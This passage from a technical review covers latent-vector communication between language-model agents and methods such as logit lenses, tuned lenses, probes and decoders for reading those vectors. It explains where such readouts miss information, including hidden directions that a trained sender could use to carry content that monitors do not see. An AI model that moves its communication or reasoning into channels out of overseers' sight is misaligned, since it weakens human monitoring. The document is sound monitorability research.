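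$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda_S\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sep}} + \lambda_A\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}$$

The task loss rewards correct responses. The separation loss compares the actor's next-token probabilities p when it receives the right message H with those when it receives a message H̃ from a different task:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sep}} = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} \mathrm{JS}\big(p(\cdot \mid C_t, H),\; p(\cdot \mid C_t, \tilde H)\big)$$

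S is the set of positions in the response, and C is the text before each position. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2 (about 0.69) for distributions that don't overlap. The minus sign means that training pushes the two predictions apart.

An actor could satisfy this term by predicting odd words whenever it receives the right message. The alignment loss discourages that by keeping its predictions close to those it would get from the written plan P:

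$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S}\Big[\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid H)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{plan}}(\cdot \mid P)\big) + \alpha\big(1 - \cos(z(H), z_{\mathrm{plan}}(P))\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is another measure of how much two distributions differ, and z stands for the normalised token scores. If the written plan makes "Thursday" the likely next word in an invitation, the vectors should also make it likely. Vectors about a tax return should lead to a different prediction.

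This loss brings the vectors closer to having the same effect as their paired text, but doesn't guarantee that they will. Its weight stays between 0.1 and 0.2, while the separation weight ranges from 0.1 to 1. The loss also compares predictions one token at a time, not over a whole task.

Training on vectors from the start was unstable, so Du and colleagues replaced the first part of the message with the plan's ordinary token embeddings, varying how much they replaced. Without this mixing, success on familiar household tasks fell from 70.5% to 33.1%. It fell to 58.8% without the separation loss, 56.9% without the alignment loss and 4.1% without the adapter. Actors without an adapter still wrote fluent responses but hardly ever completed a task.

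Du and colleagues report that the separation loss stayed near 0.69 for about 2,000 training steps and then dropped sharply. They interpret the drop as the point when the actor began to use the messages. The formula above gives a loss of 0 for identical predictions, so the published curve must show a shifted version of this loss. Du and colleagues also tested the trained actor with mismatched and noisy vectors.

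### Interlat compared with written plans

The household tasks come from ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds, heats, cleans or moves objects by typing commands. Du and colleagues allowed 20 steps per task. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, first for familiar and then for new ones:

| What the actor receives | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlat vectors | 70.5 / 65.4 | 61.2 / 57.5 | 70.7 / 70.9 |
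| Written plan, after training on written plans | 67.1 / 64.9 | 57.9 / 50.8 | 69.4 / 70.8 |
| Written plan, after training on vectors | 64.3 / 62.4 | 54.5 / 47.3 | 62.9 / 60.8 |
| No plan, after training without plans | 65.7 / 62.7 | 57.1 / 50.3 | 67.2 / 70.3 |
| No message, after training on vectors | 62.1 / 62.2 | 50.5 / 44.0 | 63.6 / 58.4 |

The fairest comparison is with the actor trained on written plans, because giving text to an actor trained on vectors puts text at a disadvantage. Against that actor, Interlat clearly leads with the smallest model, especially on new tasks. With the two larger models, its lead on new tasks is 0.5 and 0.1 points. The Llama actor loses only 0.6 points on new tasks when it gets no plan at all, so this test leaves little room for any message to help.

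Successful Interlat runs with Qwen2.5-7B took 9.4 steps on average, compared with 8.2 for the actor trained on written plans. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to more thorough exploration. The extra tasks that Interlat solved may also have needed more steps.

Written plans did better than Interlat on MATH, a collection of competition problems graded by difficulty. The actor trained on written plans scored 38.35% overall, compared with 36.88% for Interlat and 36.25% for an actor without a plan. Written plans scored 45.65% against Interlat's 40.08% at level 3, and 31.19% against 27.45% at level 4. Interlat scored higher only at level 5, the hardest, with 15.80% against 15.05%.

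Du and colleagues explain the level 5 result by saying that vectors keep several lines of reasoning open, while text commits the agent to one too early. A lead of 0.75 points is weak evidence for that, especially since Interlat improves so little on having no plan.

The adapter allows the sender and actor to be different models. A Llama actor trained on vectors from Qwen2.5-7B completed 71.0% of familiar tasks and 71.4% of new ones, slightly more than with Llama's own vectors. An observer applying an unembedding to the original vectors must still use the sender's, because the vectors come from the sender's last layer.

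### Fitting a rotation instead of training

StateBridge needs no training because it uses the paired text as a guide. The receiver already knows how to process the embedding of every token in the message, so the system can look for a transformation that moves the hidden states towards those embeddings. Peng and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. The sender writes its message. The system keeps the final-layer states of the last 64 tokens, S, and looks up the embeddings of the same tokens, R.
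2. It centres both sets and whitens them, which means rescaling each set so that it varies equally in every direction it occupies. It then finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings the whitened states closest to the whitened embeddings.
3. It gives the rotated states the spread and centre of the embeddings.
4. It sets every vector to the average length of a token embedding and moves it 30% of the way towards the nearest one.

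The second step, called orthogonal Procrustes alignment, has an exact solution:

$$Q^{*} = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert S_w Q - R_w \rVert_F^2 = U V^\top, \qquad \text{where } S_w^\top R_w = U D V^\top$$

The subscript w marks the whitened sets, and UDVᵀ is the singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation. The receiver gets the 64 resulting vectors in front of its prompt.

Peng and colleagues tested a chain of four agents that plan, criticise, refine and answer. Over five tests with Qwen3-4B, the chain averaged 78.9% with text, 80.0% with the cache-based LatentMAS and 82.4% with StateBridge. Across four models, StateBridge was best or tied for best in 22 of 26 comparisons. Some of the largest leads rest on few questions. For example, a 6.6-point lead on a 30-problem mathematics competition is a difference of two problems.

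Peng and colleagues argue that the rotation preserves the distances between the sender's states, and with them information that the tokens lack. Their equations cast doubt on this, although they do not draw the conclusion themselves. Sixty-four centred points in a space with thousands of dimensions occupy at most 63 directions. If they occupy all 63, whitening places every pair of points at the same distance, whatever the distances were before. Sixty-four different token embeddings normally end up in the same arrangement. With K for the number of points, I for the identity matrix and **1** for a column of ones,

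$$S_w S_w^\top \approx K I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top \approx R_w R_w^\top$$

The rotation can then align the two sets exactly, and the third step recovers the original token embeddings from the result. Repeated tokens and a small constant in the whitening formula cause deviations, but these contain little of the sender's state. If the software follows the equations for each message separately, StateBridge sends little more than the last 64 tokens of the text, and nearest-token projection should recover them.

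The published example fits this reading. When Peng and colleagues asked the critic to restate a medical plan, its answers with 64 and 128 vectors repeated whole phrases from the sender's final tokens. With 16 vectors, it also named symptoms missing from those tokens, but it could have taken them from the medical question, which is in its prompt template.

A result from ridge regression, a linear fit that Peng and colleagues also tried, suggests otherwise. They prove that it too returns the token embeddings when its penalty is small, yet it scored 7.5 points lower on average. The two methods evidently produced different vectors in practice. The penalty may have been large, or the software may have fitted several messages together, since Peng and colleagues mention that it runs part of the calculation once per batch. Projecting the vectors from a real run onto their nearest tokens would settle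 the question.

### Splitting the agents' states into factors

In ThoughtComm, the vectors that an agent receives depend on the states of all the agents. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, let each agent write a response and then take the hidden state of its last token. They join these states into one long vector H and train an autoencoder on it. This network's first half turns H into a list of numbers Z, called factors, and its second half f reconstructs H from them:

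$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}} = \lVert H - f(Z) \rVert_2^2 + \lVert J_f \rVert_1$$

The table of derivatives, J, shows how strongly each factor affects each number in H. Penalising the size of J makes most factors affect only some agents. Factors that affect several agents are shared, and those that affect only one are private. A second trained network turns each agent's selected factors into a short series of vectors that goes in front of the agent's next input.

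Under the selection rule, an agent receives only factors that affect its own state, which is surprising for a communication method. If only the first agent knows that Ana is away on Tuesday, and a private factor represents this, the second agent does not receive that factor.

Zheng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method separates shared factors from private ones. One condition is that the states arise from such factors through a smooth, reversible function. Their illustration gives the factors names such as "speed" and "luggage", but neither the proof nor the autoencoder supplies names for factors in a real model.

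The second network's training rewards fluent continuations that resemble what the same model would write without the added vectors. It does not reward passing on information either. Qwen3-1.7B nevertheless reached a reported 93.0% on MATH, compared with 75.8% for debating agents with fine-tuned weights and 43.6% for a single agent. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B scored 68.4%, slightly below the fine-tuned agents' 69.2%. The two systems differ in both their training and their messages, so these scores do not show how much each contributes.

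An observer can read the agents' written responses, but no word in them corresponds to a particular factor. At best, the observer can use the responses to check whether a readout has the right subject.

### Latent steps leave no paired text

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, a method in which a single model reasons in latent steps before it answers. After the question, a marker switches the model to latent mode. If latent mode begins at position i, the inputs up to position t are

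$$e(x_1), \ldots, e(x_i),\; h_i,\; h_{i+1}, \ldots, h_{t-1}$$

where e(x) is the embedding of token x and h is a last-layer hidden state after normalisation. A second marker returns the model to ordinary writing, in most experiments after a fixed number of steps.

The training data contain written reasoning, and at first the model learns to write all of it. Each later stage replaces one more written step, starting from the first, with one or more latent steps. The model receives a training signal only from the text that remains.

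Hao and colleagues stress that this training teaches a vector to help predict what comes next, not to compress the sentence it replaced. A latent step that replaces "Ana is away on Tuesday" might therefore contain that fact, the conclusion "Thursday", or something that no single sentence expresses. The deleted sentence is not paired text for the vector, and a readout that doesn't reproduce it may still be correct.

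Hao and colleagues also switched GPT-2 back early from latent steps to writing text, using logic puzzles that require finding a path through a network of relations. After k latent steps, they expected the model to write the reasoning from step k + 1 onwards. Its answers became more accurate as latent steps replaced more of the writing. The text written after the switch shows how the reasoning continued, but it does not translate the vectors before it.

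A related method, CODI, ties hidden states more closely to text. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), training aligns the model's hidden states at specific reasoning steps with those of a teacher that reasons in writing. An observer can then use the teacher's text as a reference for those steps, though the model itself did not write it.

Du and colleagues used latent steps to shorten Interlat's messages. They kept the actor and its adapter fixed and trained a separate sender to produce between 8 and 128 vectors. One loss rewards correct responses by the actor. Another keeps the average direction of the vectors, after the adapter, close to that of the full-length message. The third makes the actor's predictions under the short message match those under the long one:

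$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} = \sum_{t \in S} w_t\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t^{\mathrm{long}} \,\|\, p_t^{\mathrm{short}}\big)$$

The weight w is large where the long message made the actor more certain than it was without a message, and zero elsewhere. The sender thus learns to reproduce the effect of the long message without having to keep its words or their order.

Eight vectors are about 1.8% of the full message. With Qwen2.5-7B, a trained sender produced them in 0.20 seconds, compared with 9.19 seconds for the full message. The 24-fold speed-up that Du and colleagues advertise is for an untrained sender, which took 0.39 seconds. On familiar tasks, the success rate was 62.1% without a message, 66.4% with eight vectors from the trained sender and 70.5% with the full message, so the eight vectors kept about half of the gain. On new tasks, it was 62.2% without a message, 60.5% with eight vectors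 and 62.9% with 128. The 128-vector result has a reported spread of 2 points, so it is too close to the result without a message to show a benefit.

Du and colleagues also built a chain of three small agents, in which a strategist sends 32 vectors to a second agent, which sends 32 of its own to a third, the actor. The chain completed 62.1% of familiar tasks and 59.4% of new ones, compared with 58.3% and 51.9% for a similar chain that used text. However, if the strategist makes a mistake, people have no written record they can use to trace where it began.

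### How much text is available to check a readout

The designs are in order below, from the most written text to the least.

| Design | Source of the vectors | Where they enter | What needs training | Text for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State deltas | One to three layers, at every token | The same layers and tokens | Nothing | The whole message, which the receiver also gets |
| Interlat, full length | Last layer, at every token | Input, through an adapter | Actor and adapter | The whole plan, one token per vector |
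| StateBridge | Last layer, at the last 64 tokens | Input | Nothing | The whole message, with one token per vector at its end |
| ThoughtComm | Each agent's last token | Input | Autoencoder and second network | Whole responses, with no word-by-word match |
| Activation grafting | Layer 26, at the last prompt token | Layer 26, at the last prompt token | Nothing, or a linear map | None, but the sender can continue in writing |
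| Coconut | Last layer, at each latent step | The model's own input | The whole model | None, but the model can write the later steps |
| Interlat, compressed | Last layer, at each latent step | Input, through the fixed adapter | A separate sender | None, except another model's plan for the same task |

Someone has to save the text in the Interlat and StateBridge rows, because the receiver does not get it.

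For the last three rows, an evaluator has to create a substitute. This is easiest for activation grafting, where the sender has only read ordinary text and can continue as usual. A Coconut model has at least learned to write text after latent steps. The compressed Interlat sender learns only to produce vectors for the actor, so forcing it to continue in text may reveal little about those vectors.

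## Reading hidden states with the logit lens and trained lenses

The logit lens treats a hidden state h from any layer as if it were the final one. It normalises h, multiplies it by the unembedding W and applies softmax ("logits" are the scores before softmax):

$$\mathrm{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(h)\big)$$

The logit lens gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the readout is usually a list of the five or ten most probable tokens. The method needs no training.

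The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the logit lens and applied it to the 48 layers of the largest GPT-2 model. The tokens from the earliest layers often made no sense. Higher layers gave words of the right grammatical type, then plausible continuations, often long before the last layer. For example, one of the early guesses after "model with 175" was "million".

The logit lens works because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so a coordinate tends to keep its meaning from one layer to the next, though this isn't guaranteed. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same thing, and the lens would then return gibberish.

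### The error that the tuned lens corrects

If F is what a layer adds, the state after the last layer L is

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)$$

The logit lens treats the sum of the remaining layers' updates as zero. But those layers may add nearly the same vector whatever the text, in which case the lens is always off by about that vector.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured the logit lens's error by averaging its token probabilities over many texts and comparing them with the model's averages. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model. In one example from GPT-Neo, the lens's output was uninterpretable before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's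 top token was often the one the model had just read.

The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, called a translator, before the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{tuned}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{lens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

The vector b makes up for what the later layers add on average. The matrix A is needed because representations "may be rotated, shifted, or stretched from layer to layer", according to the software's documentation, *Tuned Lens*. Belrose and colleagues keep the model frozen and train A and b on ordinary text so that the lens's probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. Because the target is the model's own prediction rather than the correct answer, training does not reward a translator for learning facts that the model does not express.

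Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens in all the models they tried. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. This is useful for multi-agent systems, whose agents are often fine-tuned versions of a public model.

For Qwen3-8B, one matrix A would have 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or 16.8 million. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia et al., 2026) uses a compact form of the matrix that cuts the number of trained parameters by up to 98.4%.

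### What a lens returns for different messages

Full-length Interlat messages are the easiest to read because each vector is the last-layer state from which the sender generated a token. The logit lens repeats the sender's calculation and gives its next-token probabilities exactly, apart from rounding and the sampling temperature, so a tuned lens has nothing to correct. An observer only has to check whether the software saved the states before or after the final normalisation, to avoid applying it twice.

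Such a readout contains more than the paired text. If the sender gave "Thursday" a probability of 55% and "Friday" 40%, the lens shows both. The readout can also differ from the text. If the random draw picked "Friday", the readout at that position still ranks "Thursday" first, because the sender computed the vector before the draw and the next vector is the first to reflect the choice.

Activation grafting and state deltas take their vectors from inside the model, where a lens can only estimate what the remaining layers would do, and the estimate generally gets worse the more layers remain. Even a perfect estimate would cover only the sender's next token. A graft comes from the last token of the sender's prompt. If that prompt ends with "Ana is at the Eiffel Tower.", the most likely next token may be a line break, and the lens would show a line break even if the vector lets the receiver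 answer "France". With state deltas, the observer also needs the sender's starting state, because normalisation depends on the full state, not just the change.

For a latent step, the lens shows the token the model would most likely have written at that point. But the whole vector goes into the next step, where it can have effects that its token scores do not predict. Coconut's training also does not require a sensible word at these positions.

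### Two vectors with the same top token

Vectors can differ in ways that a lens doesn't show. For example, in an invented model with three coordinates and three tokens, the unembedding gives "Thursday" the row (1, 0, 0), "Friday" (0, 1, 0) and "Monday" (0, −1, 0). The third entry of every row is zero, so vectors that differ only in the third coordinate get the same scores.

The receiver uses that third coordinate later, when it writes in the invitation whether the meeting is in a "room" or on "video". At that position it gives the vector half of its attention, and the score of "room" exceeds that of "video" by half of the third coordinate.

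| State | Coordinates | "Thursday" | "Friday" | "Monday" | "room", later on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 3) | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 82% |
| B | (2, −1, −3) | 70.5% | 3.5% | 25.9% | 18% |
| C | (2, 1, −3) | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 18% |

All three vectors have the same length, so normalisation would rescale them equally and the example leaves it out.

A readout of only the most likely token for each vector gives "Thursday" for both A and B. The full list of probabilities distinguishes them by their second most likely token, but doesn't show that they lead to different venues. The probabilities cannot determine the venue, because C has exactly the same probabilities as A but leads to the same venue as B.

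Adding a vector v to the input of the unembedding W changes the token scores by Wv. The unembedding has far more rows than a hidden state has coordinates, so there is probably no direction in which Wv is exactly zero. But v barely changes the readout if Wv is small or nearly equal for all tokens, since raising every score by the same amount does not affect the softmax output. A top-ten list does not show small changes at all. Normalisation also removes the hidden state's length, so doubling the state leaves the readout unchanged, although a receiver that takes in the doubled state between its layers would give its own later additions half their usual relative weight.

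In ordinary text generation, these hidden directions in the last layer do no harm. Only the unembedding uses that layer's output, because later positions attend to keys and values that each layer computes from its input. Any part of the output that does not affect the scores is left over from earlier layers and has no further use. But when a system feeds the last-layer state into a receiver or back into the model, that part enters the first layer with the rest of the state. Interlat's adapter can then learn to use it, and a sender trained on latent steps can learn to put information in these directions.

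Models often hold information that a lens does not show, even without such training. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text in which the phrase "when people say plasma" appears twice. The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word low until the very last layers. GPT-2 must have kept the word somewhere all along to copy it.

Belrose and colleagues tested how closely the tuned lens and the model depend on the same directions. They searched layer 18 of Pythia 410M for the directions that most affect the lens, and then erased each one from the model's hidden states. The directions' effects on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. However, directions with almost no effect on the lens still changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. That change is very small,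 but it was measured on ordinary text, with a model that no one had trained to use those directions for messages.

### Adapters and rotations

Many systems change the vectors before the receiver gets them, so a lens's output depends on whether the observer applies it before or after the change. If the system in the example swapped the first and third coordinates, B would become (−3, −1, 2), which the lens decodes as "Monday" with 87% probability. The swap loses no information, and a receiver built for the new order would behave just as before. The observer has to undo the swap before applying the lens, or save the vectors before the swap happens.

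Interlat's adapter is a nonlinear network that may have no inverse, so the only safe option is to save the original states. The readout is then exact for the adapter's input but doesn't reveal its output. The adapter could drop "Friday" or strengthen the direction that selects the venue. It produces input vectors for the receiver, so the unembedding is unsuited to reading them. The unembedding is also unsuited to StateBridge's rotated vectors, for which nearest-token projection works better.

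When a linear map carries vectors from one model's middle layer to another's, the observer needs the sender's lens (its translator and unembedding) to read them before the map and the receiver's lens to read them after it.

Training a new translator on converted vectors may not help. *LatentLens* (2026), a study of image inputs, trained tuned lenses on about 1.15 million vectors representing parts of images in a language model. The lenses beat the logit lens by 1.8 points for one pair of models and did worse for the other three pairs. A likely reason is that the translator learns to match the model's prediction at each position, and predictions in the middle of an image need not be useful. The same would apply to predictions at the positions where a receiver holds another agent's vectors.

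Latent steps can also pass through a transformation, even within one model. CODI sends each vector through a small trained network before feeding it back, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) explain in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* LatentMAS uses a fixed matrix, which it calculates from the model's embedding table and unembedding:

$$W_a \approx W_{\mathrm{out}}^{\dagger}\, W_{\mathrm{in}}$$

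The dagger marks the pseudo-inverse, the closest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. The matrix should turn the output direction for "Thursday" into the input embedding of "Thursday". Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LatentLens*. For Qwen3-4B, which uses the same table for input and output, the error is negligible and the matrix changes almost nothing. For Qwen3-8B, which has two separate tables, the error is 0.919 times the size of the embedding table, which means the matrix leaves 84% of the table (0.919 squared) unexplained.

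A lens reads the hidden state before the matrix translates it, so the lens shows a sensible word however bad the translation is. A bad translation can lower scores substantially. With 20 latent steps per agent, Qwen3-8B averaged 64.2% over seven tests with the matrix and 81.5% without it. An observer could notice the problem only indirectly, from the readouts of later steps, which depend on the badly translated inputs.

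### Lens readouts of latent steps in one model

Most published tests of the lens on latent steps use one model that feeds vectors back to itself. Because the same trained model produces and uses these vectors, they are probably easier to read than a message to another agent.

In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (December 2025), Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues gave 1,000 short three-step problems to a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then each member recruits 2 more. The intermediate values are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third latent vector and 16 at the fifth. Most tokens at the other vectors had low probabilities and made little sense. Across the whole set, the model gave the intermediate values high probabilities even when its answer was wrong.

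To test whether these vectors matter, the researchers replaced them with averages from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same when those problems had the same intermediate value as the original and fell when they didn't. *Scratchpad Thinking* reports a similar pattern in CODI, where even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps calculate with them. The two accounts agree if steps are counted from zero, since the third and fifth vectors are then steps 2 and 4.

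Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the broadest scored test. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, each with six latent steps, and first checked whether the models needed those steps. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer without them, so the researchers read the vectors only on GSM8k-Aug. This is a set of school math problems on which the four models scored between 33.1% and 56.0%.

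One problem is to find how long Carmen spends on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. In the Coconut version of GPT-2, the top tokens of three latent vectors were 30, 40 and 70, which are the two products and their sum. To automate this check, a program took the ten most probable tokens of every vector and searched them for all the steps of a known solution.

For this model, the program found a complete solution in 65% of the correctly answered problems. The share rose to 93% when the program could also take starting numbers from the question. The other three models reached 65% to 71% with numbers from the question, but only 8% to 17% without them, because their vectors contain results but rarely the numbers used to compute those results.

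As a control, the program searched for solutions to other problems and found at least one of five in 2% to 8% of cases. That control is a little too easy, because the question contains nearly all the starting numbers used in the right solution but few of those used in a solution to another problem. A wrong solution built from the same question's numbers would be a harder test.

The 93% also covers only the problems that this model solved, which were a third of the total. When the four models answered wrongly, the program found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of cases. In those cases, the vectors encoded a wrong solution more strongly.

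A second test worked without a known solution. The program guessed a calculation from the top numbers in the readout, changed a number in the question and checked whether the readout changed to match. For example, if Carmen solves 4 crosswords, 30 should become 40. In the Coconut version of GPT-2, every step of a solution passed at least one of three such checks in 93% of correct answers, and all three in 67%. For wrong answers, the success rate was up to 62 percentage points lower, so an observer trying to trace an error would often find steps missing.

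The test was also limited to 460 problems in which every number is a single token. A lens scores single tokens, so a longer number or name appears as a fragment at best. Signs such as plus and times rarely appeared in the readouts, so the program had to work out how the numbers were connected. It could do this because arithmetic leaves few possibilities. Words such as "Ana", "Tuesday" and "away" could fit together in more ways, and no calculation would show which meaning the sender intended.

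Longer chains of reasoning are harder to read. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI model on calculations in which each result feeds into the next:

$$s_t = s_{t-1}\, x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

With the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 13 and the answer is 16, the remainder of 66 divided by 50. In such two-step tasks, the lens gave the intermediate result an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 across the six latent steps. In tasks with four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate results were reliably readable. Liang and Pan conclude that the model had stopped calculating step by step and was using a shorter route, so the results missing from the readout may be ones the model never calculated.

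They also found readable vectors with no measurable effect. In runs spoiled by a wrong second input, they replaced single vectors with those from a correct run. Replacing the vector at the first latent step restored about 80% of the answers, and replacing the second restored about 70%, but replacing any later one restored none. In another test, they blocked the answer's access to all latent steps except one, and any of the first four was enough for most answers. The third and fourth vectors are evidently usable copies that can't outweigh the spoiled ones. The fifth and sixth had no effect in either test, although the intermediate result could be read from them too. Pettyjohn and colleagues similarly report that in ordinary models, the parts that show a behaviour most clearly need not be the best places to change it.

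Outside arithmetic, the evidence is mainly examples. *LatentRAG* (2026) trains a model to write search queries as latent vectors. The top five tokens were usually related to the topic, and a single vector could represent a whole name, such as "William Goldman". But the system was weaker at exact wording, which matters in a message about names and dates.

The model in *Lapras* (2026), which reasons about time series, took six latent steps on an example that needed 140 tokens of written reasoning. Its lens probabilities were spread over about 22 tokens per vector. The paper interprets this spread as a sign that each step keeps several continuations open, but it would also appear if a vector mostly contained something that no token expresses.

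*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested Huginn-3.5B, a model that runs the same layers repeatedly before producing each word. The paper used the logit lens and a "coda lens", which sends the hidden state through the model's own two closing layers. It found only limited evidence of readable reasoning steps.

CODI and Coconut learn from written solutions, which may be why their vectors resemble words so closely. Cywinski and colleagues warn that models trained without such text could be harder to read, as do Dilgren and Wiegreffe. By contrast, according to *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026), SIM-CoT, a successor to CODI, supervises every latent vector separately during training through a decoder, which people can later use to read the vectors.

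### Messages between agents

No published study appears to have scored lens readouts of messages between agents. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) tests such messages by replacing them and observing the receiver, without translating them into words.

Yang and colleagues come closest, having trained classifiers, called probes, to recognise the subject of a science question from an agent's hidden states in LatentMAS. Probes and lenses both test what a simple calculation can extract from a vector, but a probe can only choose from a fixed list of subjects, while a lens can return any token.

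For the first agent in a chain of Qwen3-8B models, the probe distinguished physics, chemistry and biology equally well using the first latent state or the first state of a text-writing agent. It scored 89 out of 100 in both cases (macro-F1, which gives each subject equal weight). With the first 20 states together, its score rose to 95 for text and fell to 62 for latent steps. For narrower subfields, it scored 62 for text and 23 for latent steps.

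Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the latent states retain mainly coarse information about the question. However, the 20 states include the first one, so together they contain at least as much information as the first alone. The fall means that the later latent states made the subject harder for the probe to find, while the text-writing agent's later states made it easier.

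## Learned decoders that describe vectors in sentences

A lens returns a ranked list of tokens. It may show "Ana", "Tuesday" and "away" for a vector, but not whether Ana is away on Tuesday or on every day except Tuesday. A learned decoder is a model, trained or prompted, that takes vectors as input and writes sentences about them, so it can express how the words are connected. But it can also write plausible sentences that have nothing to do with the vectors.

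### Finding a phrase that produces the same belief

Before language models exchanged vectors, researchers trained small neural networks to do so in cooperative games. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) translates these messages into English. In one of its games, two cars that can't see each other have to reach their goals without colliding. At every step, each car sends the other a vector of 64 numbers that has no paired text.

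Andreas and colleagues therefore define meaning by belief. Two messages mean the same if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. For a message z, a speaker in situation x_a and a listener in situation x_b, the belief is

$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b)$$

It follows by Bayes' rule from how likely the speaker is to send z in each situation. For the networks, the researchers take this likelihood from a model of the networks' behaviour, and for people from records of human games. The translation of a vector z is the human phrase z′ with the smallest average divergence between the two beliefs:

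$$\mathrm{tr}(z) = \arg\min_{z'} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\beta(z, x_b)\,\|\,\beta(z', x_b)\big)\big]$$

As an invented example, suppose a vector leads the listener to assign a 90% probability to Thursday being the best day and 10% to Friday. The phrase "Thursday looks best" leads to probabilities of 95% and 5%, and "not Tuesday" leads to 50% and 50%. The divergences are 0.02 and 0.37, so the method chooses "Thursday looks best".

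Andreas and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified game with rewards between 0 and 1, a listener who acts rationally on a translation with divergence D loses at most √(2D) of the expected reward. This bound is 0.20 for the better phrase in the example and 0.86 for the vaguer one, so it is useful only when the divergence is small.

They considered choosing the phrase that makes the listener act correctly instead, but rejected it because such a phrase can be false. In their example, a language has only two words for shapes, "few" and "many" sides, and the listener has to pull a lever according to the shape's size. To make the listener pull the right lever for a hexagon, the translator would have to say "few", which would give a person the wrong idea of the message.

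For the driving game, the researchers recorded nearly 400 games between people, with more than 2,000 messages. They then gave translated vectors to a simulated human listener, which had to guess which of two situations the sender had been in. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random translations and 45% for translations chosen by how often people used a phrase in the same situations. The simulated listener reached 77% with messages written by people, and the networks reached 85% with their own vectors, so the translations lost most of the content.

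The method can only choose among phrases that people used in the game, and it needs a list of possible situations with their probabilities. Language-model agents discuss too many subjects for such a list. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) uses a related idea that needs no human phrases. It trains a decoder to infer the state of a game from the agents' messages, and scores the decoder by how well the inferred state predicts the agents' actions. The decoder outputs this state, such as the location of a goal, rather than a sentence.

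### Asking a model to describe a vector placed inside it

Language models already process hidden states and write sentences, so an observer can try to have a model describe a vector without extra training. Two methods from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, do this. The observer runs the model on an interpretation prompt, such as "The name of the city is", but replaces the hidden state at one position with the vector. The model then continues the text. If the vector comes from a different model, a linear map has to convert it first.

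Activation grafting performs the same operation on the receiver. An observer could therefore read a graft by inserting it into a copy of the receiver whose prompt contains a question, such as "Where is Ana?", instead of the usual task.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested Patchscopes on Llama-3.1-8B with six kinds of factual question, such as the currency of a country named in the sender's text. Patchscopes answered 38% correctly on average under the usual scoring rule, in which the vector is inserted at every layer in turn and a question counts as correct if any of the resulting outputs contains the answer. With one source layer and one target layer, the average fell to about 10%.

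An untrained model can only describe what it is able to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) examined this limit in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mainly using Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first measured how a small change in a hidden state at layer ℓ and position t changes the final hidden states at that position and all later ones. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gives one matrix per layer:

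$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

The Jacobian lens multiplies a hidden state by this matrix before the usual normalisation and unembedding. For every token in the vocabulary, it defines a direction that makes the model more likely to write that token, now or later. In the last few layers it agrees closely with the logit lens, so it would add little for messages made of last-layer states.

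In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the "Soccer" part of the hidden state for an equal amount of "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

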